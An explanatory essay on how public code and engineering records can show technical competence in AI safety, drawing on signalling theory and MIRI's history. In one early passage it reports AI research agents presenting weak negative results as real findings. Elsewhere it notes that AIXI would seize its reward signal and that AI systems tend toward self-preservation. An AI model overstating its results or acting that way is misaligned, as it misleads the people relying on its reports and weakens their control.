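# What public code and engineering work show about technical expertise in AI safety

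## What is technical competence, and how can public work be evidence of it?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field includes engineers who train and test models, mathematicians, philosophers, policy analysts, and writers who have never trained a model. Many of their claims are about systems that do not exist yet, so outsiders cannot simply check the claims against the facts, and often look at the person making them instead. One common check is to look at the person's public engineering record, if there is one. This record is everything a person or organisation has built that outsiders can inspect, such as code, models, tools and training logs.

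How much public work shows about technical competence depends on what the term means. In arguments about AI, it covers at least four abilities: writing reliable software, running machine-learning research, building a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time), and judging the dangers of AI. Many people have more than one of these abilities, but good evidence of one can be nearly useless as evidence of another.

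### Four abilities

Writing reliable software is the most familiar of the four, and it takes more than writing code. In *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) point out that an expert developer must also be good at working out what a program has to do, testing and debugging, and that objective measures of this expertise are hard to find. A program that has worked for years on input its developer did not anticipate is much better evidence of these skills than one that ran once on the developer's laptop.

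Machine-learning research uses software to find out something new about how models learn or behave. The researcher has to pick a question, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) showed how different this can be from engineering, though they tested AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and not people. For each of two papers that were not yet public, they gave an agent the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

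The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had tested their ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings, and when automated reviewers criticised the design, they mostly added caveats and carried on. The result shows that a worker can have engineering skill without research skill, although two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and the two skills may not separate in the same way in humans. Most tests of AI systems on research would have missed this gap because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, they cover narrower tasks, such as reproducing a published study from its code and data or raising a known score.

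Building a frontier model also requires working at a large scale. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Large teams divide the work on data, hardware, algorithms and repairs, so hardly any individual could claim to have all the skills needed. Skill on small problems also may not carry over to frontier models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers it plausible that AI agents can find good solutions to many "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms in use at the frontier. This is a tentative judgement about AI agents, but the same worry applies to a person whose public work consists of small models.

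Judging the dangers of AI draws on knowledge that engineers may never need. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various concepts. All of them had more than a passing familiarity with machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Safety researchers knew the safety concepts better than the other experts did, and the machine-learning concepts slightly less well. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and just 9% of the sample were safety researchers, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Familiarity with a term is also an imperfect measure of judgment, since someone can define instrumental convergence and reason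 badly about it, or reason well about the danger without knowing the term.

### What public work consists of

Public work can be evidence of skill in software, research or model training, depending on its form. A repository stores a project's code and a history of who changed what and when. It is mainly evidence of software skill, because readers can see the tests, the bugs and how long the bugs lasted. A tool that other people use is stronger evidence of the same skill, because its users have in effect tested it. Code published with a paper is evidence of machine-learning research skill, because other researchers can rerun the experiments and check whether they get the reported numbers. A model released with its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which others need to run it) is evidence that its makers can train a model, although many such releases are adjustments of a model that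 another organisation pretrained. A training log records a training run, including its crashes, restarts and error curves. Of these forms, it comes closest to showing the work of building a frontier model, where much of the difficulty is keeping a very long run from going wrong.

None of these directly involves judging risk. Safety tooling, meaning software for testing, inspecting or monitoring AI models, comes closest because its makers have to decide which behaviour to worry about. But a programmer can still write excellent software for a badly chosen test.

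### Why some public work carries information

Spence's economic theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a display of this sort carries information. He considers an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them, only things like their education. His central point is that education separates good applicants from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to get. If it is equally hard for everyone, applicants facing the same rewards make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing. On this account, a signal is something observable that is easier to produce for people who have a hidden quality than for people who lack it.

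Spence's own example has two groups of workers. The less able are worth 1 to the employer and the more able are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker *y*/2. Suppose that the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y\** and 1 to everybody else. Nobody will then study past the threshold, or stop partway to it, because the extra study costs something and earns nothing. So each worker compares two options:

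- A less able worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and stays out if *y\** is greater than 1.
- A more able worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and studies if *y\** is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, a less able worker who studied would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, while a more able worker who studies ends up with 1.25. The employer is right to believe that educated workers are better, even though nobody in this example learns anything from their education.

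Some of the complications that Spence discusses matter a great deal for code. The cost of a signal includes time and mental strain as well as money, and it varies for reasons unrelated to ability, which makes the signal less reliable. A gifted programmer with small children may find a weekend project harder to complete than a mediocre one with free evenings. A characteristic can also be a signal for one kind of job and not for another, because its cost may fall with one ability and be unrelated to a second. And a signal can cost too much for anyone to send. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would not separate the groups and three would not be worth anyone's while. For a private individual, pretraining a frontier model is like the three-unit block, because it would be strong evidence of ability but almost no one can afford to do it.

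Programmers do seem to use public code as a signal to employers. In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) tracked about 22,900 developers who moved house between 2015 and 2021 through their activity on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. Roughly a third of them changed jobs at the same time. During the months of job search, this group made about 12% more public contributions than people who moved for other reasons. Other users bookmarked and copied the extra projects less than usual, so some public code exists partly for show. The comparison establishes that people try to signal, but not whether better programmers do so more, as Spence's condition requires.

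The best evidence of a case where the condition failed concerns prose. Workers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, apply with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs there and found that, before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower (bids ran from $30 to $250). Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

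In April 2023 the platform gave many of its workers a button that instantly wrote a tailored proposal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, report that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%, though GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the button may not have been the only cause. The correlation also fell for proposals written without the button. Employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so tailoring a proposal by hand lost much of its value too. Employers put more weight on workers' reputation scores instead, which may have been a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. In their simulation of a market where proposals carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able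 fifth 14% more often. The effect on the real market may have been smaller, since Cui and colleagues found no change in overall rates of hiring or job completion in the months after the launch.

### How far one project should move an opinion

Spence's condition separates displays that carry some information from displays that carry none. The usual measure of how much a display carries is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the rule for using it. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

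Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose that one candidate in five has the ability in question. Of the able candidates, 30% have a strong public project. Of the rest, 3% do, perhaps because a friend did the hard part or because they followed a good tutorial. Among 1,000 candidates the numbers come out like this:

| | Strong public project | No such project | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
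| Able | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not able | 24 | 776 | 800 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Finding a project has a likelihood ratio of 30% divided by 3%, or 10. This raises the odds that a candidate is able from 0.25 (1 to 4) to 2.5, a probability of about 71%. This matches the table, where 60 of the 84 candidates with a project are able. Finding no project has a likelihood ratio of 70% divided by 97%, or about 0.72, which lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.18 and the probability from 20% to about 15%.

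So a project more than triples the probability, and the lack of one lowers it by five percentage points. Doctors use the same arithmetic to interpret diagnostic tests, with a rough scale for likelihood ratios. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, consider a ratio of 10 large, while *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* classifies ratios between 0.5 and 1 as a minimal decrease in probability.

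The two effects are unequal because the probability before looking must equal the average of the two probabilities after looking, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. If finding a project raises the estimate, finding none must lower it. Only 8.4% of the candidates have a project, so finding one can raise the estimate a lot, but finding none can lower it only slightly. Absence is strong evidence only where nearly every able person leaves a public record, and programmers in general do not. Only around a fifth of code contributions on GitHub go to public repositories, according to Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck.

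Even a ratio of 10 only multiplies the prior odds, so a strong project from a member of a group in which ability is rare still leaves plenty of doubt. Parikh and colleagues give the example of an eye scan with a ratio of 20 for glaucoma, a disease that about 2.5% of the relevant population have. A positive scan on its own raises the probability to a little over a third, so the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. The ratios for separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Five repositories that one person built in the same way, with the same help, are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

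### Three questions to put to any artefact

Readers rarely know the two percentages behind the ratio (30% and 3% in the example) for a real project. They can still estimate them roughly by asking who did the work, how hard it was, and how closely it relates to the claimed ability.

Provenance is the question of which person or AI system produced the work a project displays. Large projects have many contributors, and the best-known person associated with one may have written little of it. AI has made provenance much harder to establish. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for traces of AI coding agents in 12,794 recent projects of some size and popularity, and found them in about 72%, compared with 26% of a larger set of older projects. Both figures are probably too low, because some users leave no trace. *Detecting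 AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) notes that any search relying on a single kind of trace will undercount. Even when a trace is found, it doesn't show how much the agent contributed, which could be anything from a corrected typo to the entire design.

Difficult work is evidence of competence because it is much harder for people who lack the ability than for those who have it. Difficulty that money can remove does not count for much, since renting more chips makes a training run larger without making its owner more skilled. Outsiders also need time to judge how difficult a piece of work was. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) studied the achievement badges that GitHub displays on users' profiles. In its interviews, people involved in hiring said they trusted GitHub activity more than a list of skills on a CV, but employers looked only at the parts they could check quickly. The study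 therefore recommends displays that are hard for a job seeker to produce but easy for an employer to verify, a combination that raw code seldom offers.

When a project is impressive, it is easy to forget to check how closely the work matches the ability claimed. Suppose one programmer wrote a compiler alone, and thousands of others now rely on it. The authorship is clear and the work was very hard. The compiler is excellent evidence that the programmer can write reliable software, but very weak evidence that they can estimate how likely a future model is to deceive its developers.

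## How did "what have you built?" become an argument about AI safety researchers?

Many of the arguments over engineering records in AI safety have been about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was publishing plans for a superhuman AI by the late 1990s. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's first stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" means having goals compatible with what humans want. Since the institute proposed to build an AI, not just warn about AI, outsiders could reasonably ask whether it had the skills.

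### Flare

One of the institute's first projects was a programming language. In *PROJ: Flare*, an email to a mailing list on 16 July, Yudkowsky (2001), then 21, invited programmers to help create a language for AI work. He described the documents he was releasing as informal and quickly written. The project had no money, and he wanted someone else to lead it, probably a programmer in Atlanta who could volunteer part-time. Eight days later, *Fwd: flare announcement* (Yudkowsky and Myshkin, 2001) announced the formal launch, with Dmitriy Myshkin as leader.

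Flare's main idea was to store programs as XML, a format for trees of data in which every part has a label, so that a programmer could attach a note to any part of a program without disturbing the rest. This is harder in LISP, an old family of languages popular in AI research. LISP stores programs as lists, the same form it uses for data, so one LISP program can easily read and rewrite another. But the meaning of an item often depends on its position. In the list `(plus 2 2)`, the first item names the operation and the others are the numbers to add, so a new item at the front would take the operation's place.

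The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) explains why this would help an AI improve its own code. The AI would read a function's notes to learn its purpose, then change the function. If the change broke a declared rule, such as one against altering anything outside the function, Flare would report an error. Otherwise, the AI would measure the new version against a test stored with the function. It could start doing this before it could decode machine-level instructions.

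The foreword is titled "Earth needs Flare", and the institute expected to use the language to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Yet in the same document it attributed at least nine-tenths of the work on a self-improving AI to cognitive science, which has little to do with programming languages, so even a finished Flare would have been a small part of that work.

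The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to write the first line of code in late August, and planned to imitate Flare in Python if the language was not ready in time. It is unclear how much code the volunteers wrote. *Flare Programming Language* (2001), the project's page on the open-source hosting site SourceForge, lists no release, and the project still called the language a "proposed design" on its own home page. The institute officially cancelled Flare in 2003, according to Timelines.

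Abandonment alone is weak evidence about the designers' skill, because able people also abandon most of their ambitious side projects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of able designers who announce a new language never finish it, compared with 98% of less able designers. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.92, which would hardly change anyone's opinion. It is also unclear who was responsible for the failure. The home page credits Yudkowsky with specifications and architecture, Myshkin with managing the project, and three other people with further architecture and engineering. Yudkowsky was mainly responsible for the design, but a team under Myshkin, who answered only to the institute's board, had to turn it into software.

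The contents of the documents are more informative because readers can check them. *Goals of Flare*, which Yudkowsky probably wrote, says its author had plenty of experience in C++ and none in LISP, although much of its case for Flare was a comparison with LISP. On the mailing list, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add an element to `(plus 2 2)` without breaking it. Gingell (2001) replied with working code in *Re: PROJ: Flare*. Adding an item to the front produced a new list and left the old one intact, still giving the answer 4. The new list would no longer work as an addition, so Yudkowsky's point about position still held, but he was arguing about the details of a language he had apparently never used.

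The choice of XML is harder to assess. In *Re: PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted XML's labelled tree structure, and that its angle-bracket text format would matter only for saving files or inspecting Flare's internals. In *RE: PROJ: Flare*, another list member, Reason, thought XML was the best choice for the institute's purposes.

### The Eliza jibe

Ten years later, programmers argued about these documents on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. One user asked what Yudkowsky had accomplished in his own field, because the user wanted an answer to the jibe that he pretended to be an AI researcher but probably hadn't written "so much as an Eliza bot". ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, and beginning programmers often write imitations of it as an exercise.

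Somebody offered Flare as an answer, but programmers criticized it. One said that looking at Flare had lowered their estimate of Yudkowsky's skill, because basing a language on XML was a bad decision inspired by a fad, though they were sure he had improved since. Another thought this slightly harsh and found one of the underlying ideas interesting, but complained that the plans were far too big for a small team. This programmer also said that Yudkowsky had presented a method of managing memory as new when it sounded just like one in use for decades. A third, who had written a compiler for a commercial product, objected that the documents were full of praise for Flare but contained hardly any Flare code.

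The compiler writer also admitted that most of this bad impression was hindsight, since everyone now knew that Flare had failed. This counts the failure twice, once as itself and again as a weakness that readers seem to find in the documents. The complaint about XML is especially doubtful for this reason, because Reason had reached the opposite conclusion in 2001, before the outcome was known. The complaints about the missing example programs and the memory method hold up better, because a careful reader could have made both on the day the documents appeared.

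Other users thought code was the wrong thing to look for. Some said that Yudkowsky was a theorist who no longer claimed to be programming an AI. They pointed to his work on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and his early account of the problem of Friendly AI. One argued that building a thriving organisation was a bigger achievement than any code he could have written alone, and another mentioned that he had persuaded the investor Peter Thiel to donate $1.1 million. A sceptic replied that this showed marketing skill.

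The theorists' defence is a fair answer to the jibe, since a person can do good work on decision theory without writing a chatbot. The fundraising is much weaker evidence. Thiel presumably donated because he liked the institute's ideas or its people, so his donation adds little evidence beyond the ideas themselves. And if the institute ever built an AI, it would need someone who could program, though not necessarily Yudkowsky. One user asked for the greatest technical accomplishment of anyone on the staff, which was a better question than the one about Eliza.

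### Karnofsky's request for achievements

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been asking the institute similar questions from a donor's point of view. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he doubted that donating to this institute would help.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. He told them that he knew very little about AI research, so he was looking for other signs that they had "rare insights, capabilities, and general rationality". He saw few achievements he would call "impressive", meaning success at something that many people have tried and few have managed. His examples were patents, publications and commercially viable innovations. The institute's publications were in philosophy, and he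 considered their relevance questionable. He argued that people with such rare abilities ought to be able to turn them into something outsiders could recognise, though he didn't claim that the mission required any of these achievements.

The staff agreed that they had to prove themselves, and blamed their lack of results partly on changes of direction. They said Flare could have taken off and been "impressive", but Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. Karnofsky accepted that this might be a good reason but said he would still wait for actual achievements. When the staff worried that publishing general AI techniques could be dangerous, he suggested products in harmless areas, such as speech recognition or translation. He said these would bring in money and prestige and give the staff a demanding goal to hold themselves to. The staff disagreed but said they might reconsider.

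The institute had some connection with public software by then. In 2008 it had given a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. The code of its forecasting website, The Uncertain Future, became public in the month of the interview. Karnofsky mentions neither project in his notes, and they probably wouldn't have changed his mind. A company had donated a large body of OpenCog's code, so the project is poor evidence of the institute's own skill, and a forecasting website isn't something many people have tried and failed to build.

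Karnofsky's definition of "impressive" fits Spence's account of signals well, because something many capable people have tried and failed to do is hard to achieve without unusual ability. A successful speech recogniser would have been good evidence that the institute's staff could do machine-learning research, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that they couldn't. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year in total, and companies with far larger budgets were already competing in speech recognition. A small group with a real insight into AI safety would probably have had no such product either, especially if it never tried to make one.

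Later in 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had donated to the institute, cited an engineer's endorsement. In a published exchange between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as telling AI developers that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". This was more relevant than a translation program would have been, since Looks had relevant engineering experience and was commenting on Yudkowsky's ideas. But it was one person's opinion, and Karnofsky had told the institute that the famous people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore its arguments.

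Tallinn also wanted research tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if its behaviour departed from what its developers expected. A working tripwire would have involved both programming and some judgement about danger, so it would have matched the institute's claims better than speech recognition did. Tallinn conceded that a tripwire's value would be hard to assess, because nobody knew how long it would be before an AI needed one.

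### Essays on basketball

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He first criticised its arguments about AI, then considered whether its staff were the right people to support. With most charities he could look at whether an activity had worked before, but the institute was attempting something new, so he had to rely heavily on his impression of its general competence.

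Karnofsky had a poor impression of the institute. He mentioned the theft of $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, and a shortage of clear arguments and impressive endorsements. He gave particular attention to what he saw as a belief among its staff and supporters that they were unusually rational. Supporters had pointed him to the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking that Yudkowsky finished in 2009. Karnofsky enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them, but he didn't think they proved that Yudkowsky was rational, just as enjoyable and plausible essays about good basketball players wouldn't prove that their author could play. He thought the best evidence of rationality was "objectively impressive achievements", such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations, along with the accumulation of wealth and power.

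The basketball comparison is a little unfair to the essays, because it is hard to write a good essay about reasoning without doing some, while anyone can write about basketball without jumping or shooting. But describing a mistake is much easier than avoiding it when money or pride is at stake, and the Sequences are poor evidence of whether their author avoids the mistakes they describe. The comparison also fits some of the institute's claims better than others. It works well against a claim to be able to build a safe AI, because building one is like playing the game. It works less well against a claim to have spotted a danger in other people's designs, because a good basketball scout need not be a good player.

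Karnofsky also wanted achievements as a source of feedback, because he thought complicated plans usually fail without it. The institute hoped to work out a theory of Friendly AI and then use it to make a superhuman machine safe, with little chance to correct errors. Building and selling something useful would at least have shown the staff how often their confident plans went wrong. On this argument, the product didn't have to involve AI, and the staff would benefit whether or not it impressed donors.

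### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, saw a draft of the essay and told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) nevertheless rejected commercial products, which he thought would usually be "large distractions" from the mission. He agreed that the institute should test itself where it could, but pointed out that research about the next 30 years cannot get quick feedback. His own example weakens this excuse, because he acknowledged that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which worked on similarly distant problems, had produced many peer-reviewed papers and won major awards. Peer review can't establish whether a forecast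 about 2040 is right, but it exposes the reasoning to people who have no stake in it.

He also thought Karnofsky had misunderstood rationality. In cognitive science, the word refers roughly to forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. A person who doesn't want to be rich can be perfectly rational and poor. This is a good objection to using wealth as a general test, but the institute could still be judged by its own goals. It wanted to run an effective organisation, and Muehlhauser admitted that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about that. He explained the lack of research by saying that the institute had concentrated on winning supporters because a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year.

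In a comment under this reply, Yudkowsky asked readers to judge him on his writings. He said that if these had not convinced them that he might identify good mathematical problems to work on, they should probably fund a different organisation. He had never claimed to be good at managing people, which he considered a separate skill. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives a donor who can't assess the mathematics little basis for a decision.

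Yudkowsky's main reply, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), addressed Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", meaning software that works out plans and shows them to a human instead of acting on them. Yudkowsky did not respond to the request for achievements, but he described the skill he thought the work required. A "Friendly AI programmer", he wrote, looks at the mathematics of a proposed AI and sees what the system would do in the real world. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal AI that acts to maximise a reward. He thought a specialist should be able to see from the equations that it would try to take control of its own reward signal, and he reported that Hutter had come to agree after discussions with the institute's staff.

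This is better evidence for the institute than Flare was against it, because it concerns the ability the institute most needed, and the person who changed their mind had the most reason to resist. But it is a single case, and the account comes only from Yudkowsky. He also proposed a kind of test, offering to show a neutral judge how any AI design would go wrong if someone specified it precisely enough. A series of such demonstrations would have been impressive and would have required no code. But a critic who condemns every design will catch all the dangerous ones even if he can't tell them from safe ones, so a fair test would have to include some designs that the judge already had good reason to think sound.

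Karnofsky answered in the comments that he expected organisations with broader missions to be more impressive. To judge the institute on a narrow mission, such as analysing how one might design a provably safe goal for an AI, it could be enough to compare it with the few others attempting the same thing. In April 2013 the institute narrowed its work, announcing that it would do less public outreach and more work on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its formal mission still allowed for building a superhuman AI "as necessary", according to Timelines, but its software record was now less relevant to its daily work.

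### The seed AI programmer page

The old documents kept their influence. Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, described conversations with machine-learning researchers about the risks of superintelligence. Many had never heard of any effort to reduce these risks. One had, and held a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him, including effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The researcher cited *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, a 2003 page about joining the institute's future team to build an AI designed to improve itself. The researcher said a crank had clearly written it, and Kaufman himself at first took it for a parody.

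The passages Kaufman quotes make the reaction easy to understand. Yudkowsky warned of tight competition for the limited "slots for nongeniuses", and was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". He also wrote that much of the page was there to scare people away. Yet for the more routine jobs he asked for "programming ability, experience, and sustained reliable output", very close to what his critics wanted to see from him. He was treating programming as a skill the institute could hire for, separate from the deeper problems of AI.

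The page contains no code, so it is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's programming. It is better evidence of how he saw himself and the academic field at 23 or 24. An AI researcher might reasonably conclude from it that he would be slow to accept correction from experts, which matters for someone who makes confident claims about AI. It does not show that his arguments about AI were wrong, much less that everyone associated with him was a crank.

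Kaufman wondered whether to consider the page when evaluating MIRI in 2017, noting that it was much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's recent work. That explains why people kept returning to it, but doesn't make it more relevant. The researcher had reacted just as badly to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky that Kaufman dated to 2007. But Yudkowsky had announced a draft in April 2002, so the paper comes from nearly the same period as the page and adds little about how he thought later.

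Kaufman also wrote to Yudkowsky to ask whether he now saw the page as a scientist might see a 2003 paper that the field had moved on from, or as one the scientist would retract. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said his view was more like the first.

Because Yudkowsky declined to disown the page at 37, readers can hardly excuse it as the work of his younger self. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, which would cover the launch of Flare but not a page from 2003. The time that had passed is a better reason for caution. Programming skill can change completely in 14 years, so in 2017 neither Flare nor the page was much use for judging whether Yudkowsky could program. Old forecasts, however, become more useful with age, because people can compare them with what happened. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference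 and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reopened the argument over his early record because people who are new to AI tend to defer to those they regard as experts and need some way to decide how much. For that purpose, the prediction that Flare would solve problems that no other language could is more informative than the fact that nobody finished it.

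## What does it mean when there is no public code?

Flare left documents that people can debate, but many people who make claims about AI have published no code at all. A lack of public code is harder to interpret, because people with very different careers can have none. How much it shows about someone's expertise depends on how many capable people in the same position would also have published no code.

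### Reasons for an empty record

The most common reason for having no public code is probably that an employer owns the work. An engineer at a bank or an AI company may write excellent code every day and have no right to show it. Until 2016, GitHub also left private work off the activity chart visitors saw on a user's profile, so a busy professional could look idle. People like this may have other evidence of skill. When MIRI hired the programmer James Payor in 2018, its *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentioned his three years at a software startup and his silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics. The medal is good evidence of programming ability because contestants solve the same hard problems under supervision.

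Other people work on theory. One of MIRI's main results before 2018 was logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Mathematicians can check the published proofs without a code repository.

Publishing also takes time. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, mentioned in 2018 that he had solved a version of one of the institute's old problems, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He was spending little time on papers. In its review of the year, written in 2019, MIRI still called the paper forthcoming. Lack of time is a good explanation for a gap of a year or two, but not for one of ten years.

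Finally, some people withhold work because they think publishing it would be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Outsiders can often confirm that someone works for a secretive company or in a theoretical field, but they can hardly confirm that an idea is dangerous without seeing it.

### The argument from danger

When Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in 2011, they said they feared that publishing general techniques could help someone build an unfriendly AI before a friendly one. Karnofsky doubted that this risk outweighed the benefits of releasing products in harmless fields such as translation.

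The staff's worry was more reasonable than he allowed. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, so a real insight into translation could have sped up the AI that the institute feared. But this is only a reason not to publish a new method. A company can sell a translation program without explaining how it works, and a program built from standard techniques has no new method to reveal.

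Karnofsky's suggestion has a different weakness, which is that the safest things to release are built from ideas everyone already has, and they mostly show software skill. The institute also claimed rare insight into AI, which is much harder to demonstrate safely.

### MIRI's 2018 policy

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

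The research was also new for MIRI, which had mostly done mathematics and was now writing software to test its ideas. Modern AI models learn by gradient descent, which changes a model's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. This works very well, but even the developers are unsure how the finished model reaches its answers. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent with a method that was as widely useful but that people could understand from the start. It wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Soares was therefore recruiting software engineers. He wanted people with the ability of a "high-end Google programmer" but did not require a doctorate or experience in machine learning.

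Soares had other reasons for secrecy besides danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining ideas to outsiders takes time. He also thought half-formed ideas would be of little use to others. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which helped other scientists far less than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later worked out from them. Researchers, including Soares, had also noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might help someone build a more powerful AI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, because they could have ideas first and worry about publishing them later.

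Soares contrasted two kinds of discovery to explain when publishing could be dangerous. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how far off the answer could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing a discovery like that would be safe. Probability theory was central to discovering methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so itself. Soares thought a theory of safe AI might resemble either one, and that nobody could tell in advance which.

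This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it would justify hiding almost any basic research on AI, because the consequences of basic research are always hard to predict. Soares acknowledged that some of the staff's fears had looked "paranoid or silly" afterwards. Still, the fears seem to have been sincere, and MIRI did not invent the danger in 2018 to cover for a bad year. The institute had raised the same worry in 2011, and according to Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes, it had worried about whether logical induction was safe to release, although the result had no practical use.

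Soares also listed the drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from other scientists, and leave donors less able to judge whether the work deserved their money.

### The people MIRI hired

MIRI added three researchers in 2018: Payor, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Edward Kmett. Kmett had a very large public engineering record. According to MIRI (2018), he maintained a significant share of the libraries (collections of reusable code) around Haskell's core and had popularised "lenses", a tool for reaching and changing parts of a larger data structure. MIRI's research staff grew by eight in the two years to December 2019, and MIRI (2019) expected it to reach 20 with the next recruit. One of the newcomers, Jeremy Schlatter, had worked at Google and OpenAI. His public projects included a debugger for the programming language Go and OpenAI's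 bot for the video game Dota 2.

So MIRI could point to public code by its staff while publishing none from the project. That code was good evidence that MIRI had people who could write difficult software, although Kmett spent much of his time on his own plan for more reliable programming languages. It was almost no evidence that the new research was on the right track, because the ideas hadn't come from the engineers. Soares traced them to Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself.

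### How the research went

Because the work was hidden, outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own reports. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. At the end of 2019, Soares said progress had been slower than expected, but he expected exciting results "reasonably soon". A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, and some of the staff who had worked on it were leaving.

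Soares did not know whether the project failed because of the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. If the theory was wrong, the engineers may have done excellent work on a bad idea. An outsider might have been able to tell from the code which explanation was right, but the project was secret.

The failure is weak evidence against anyone's competence, since replacing gradient descent was always unlikely to work. The announcement counts in favour of MIRI's honesty, because a secretive organisation could easily have kept quiet. But Soares's optimism in 2019 lasted only a year, which is a reason not to rely on an organisation's own account of hidden work, even when that account is honest.

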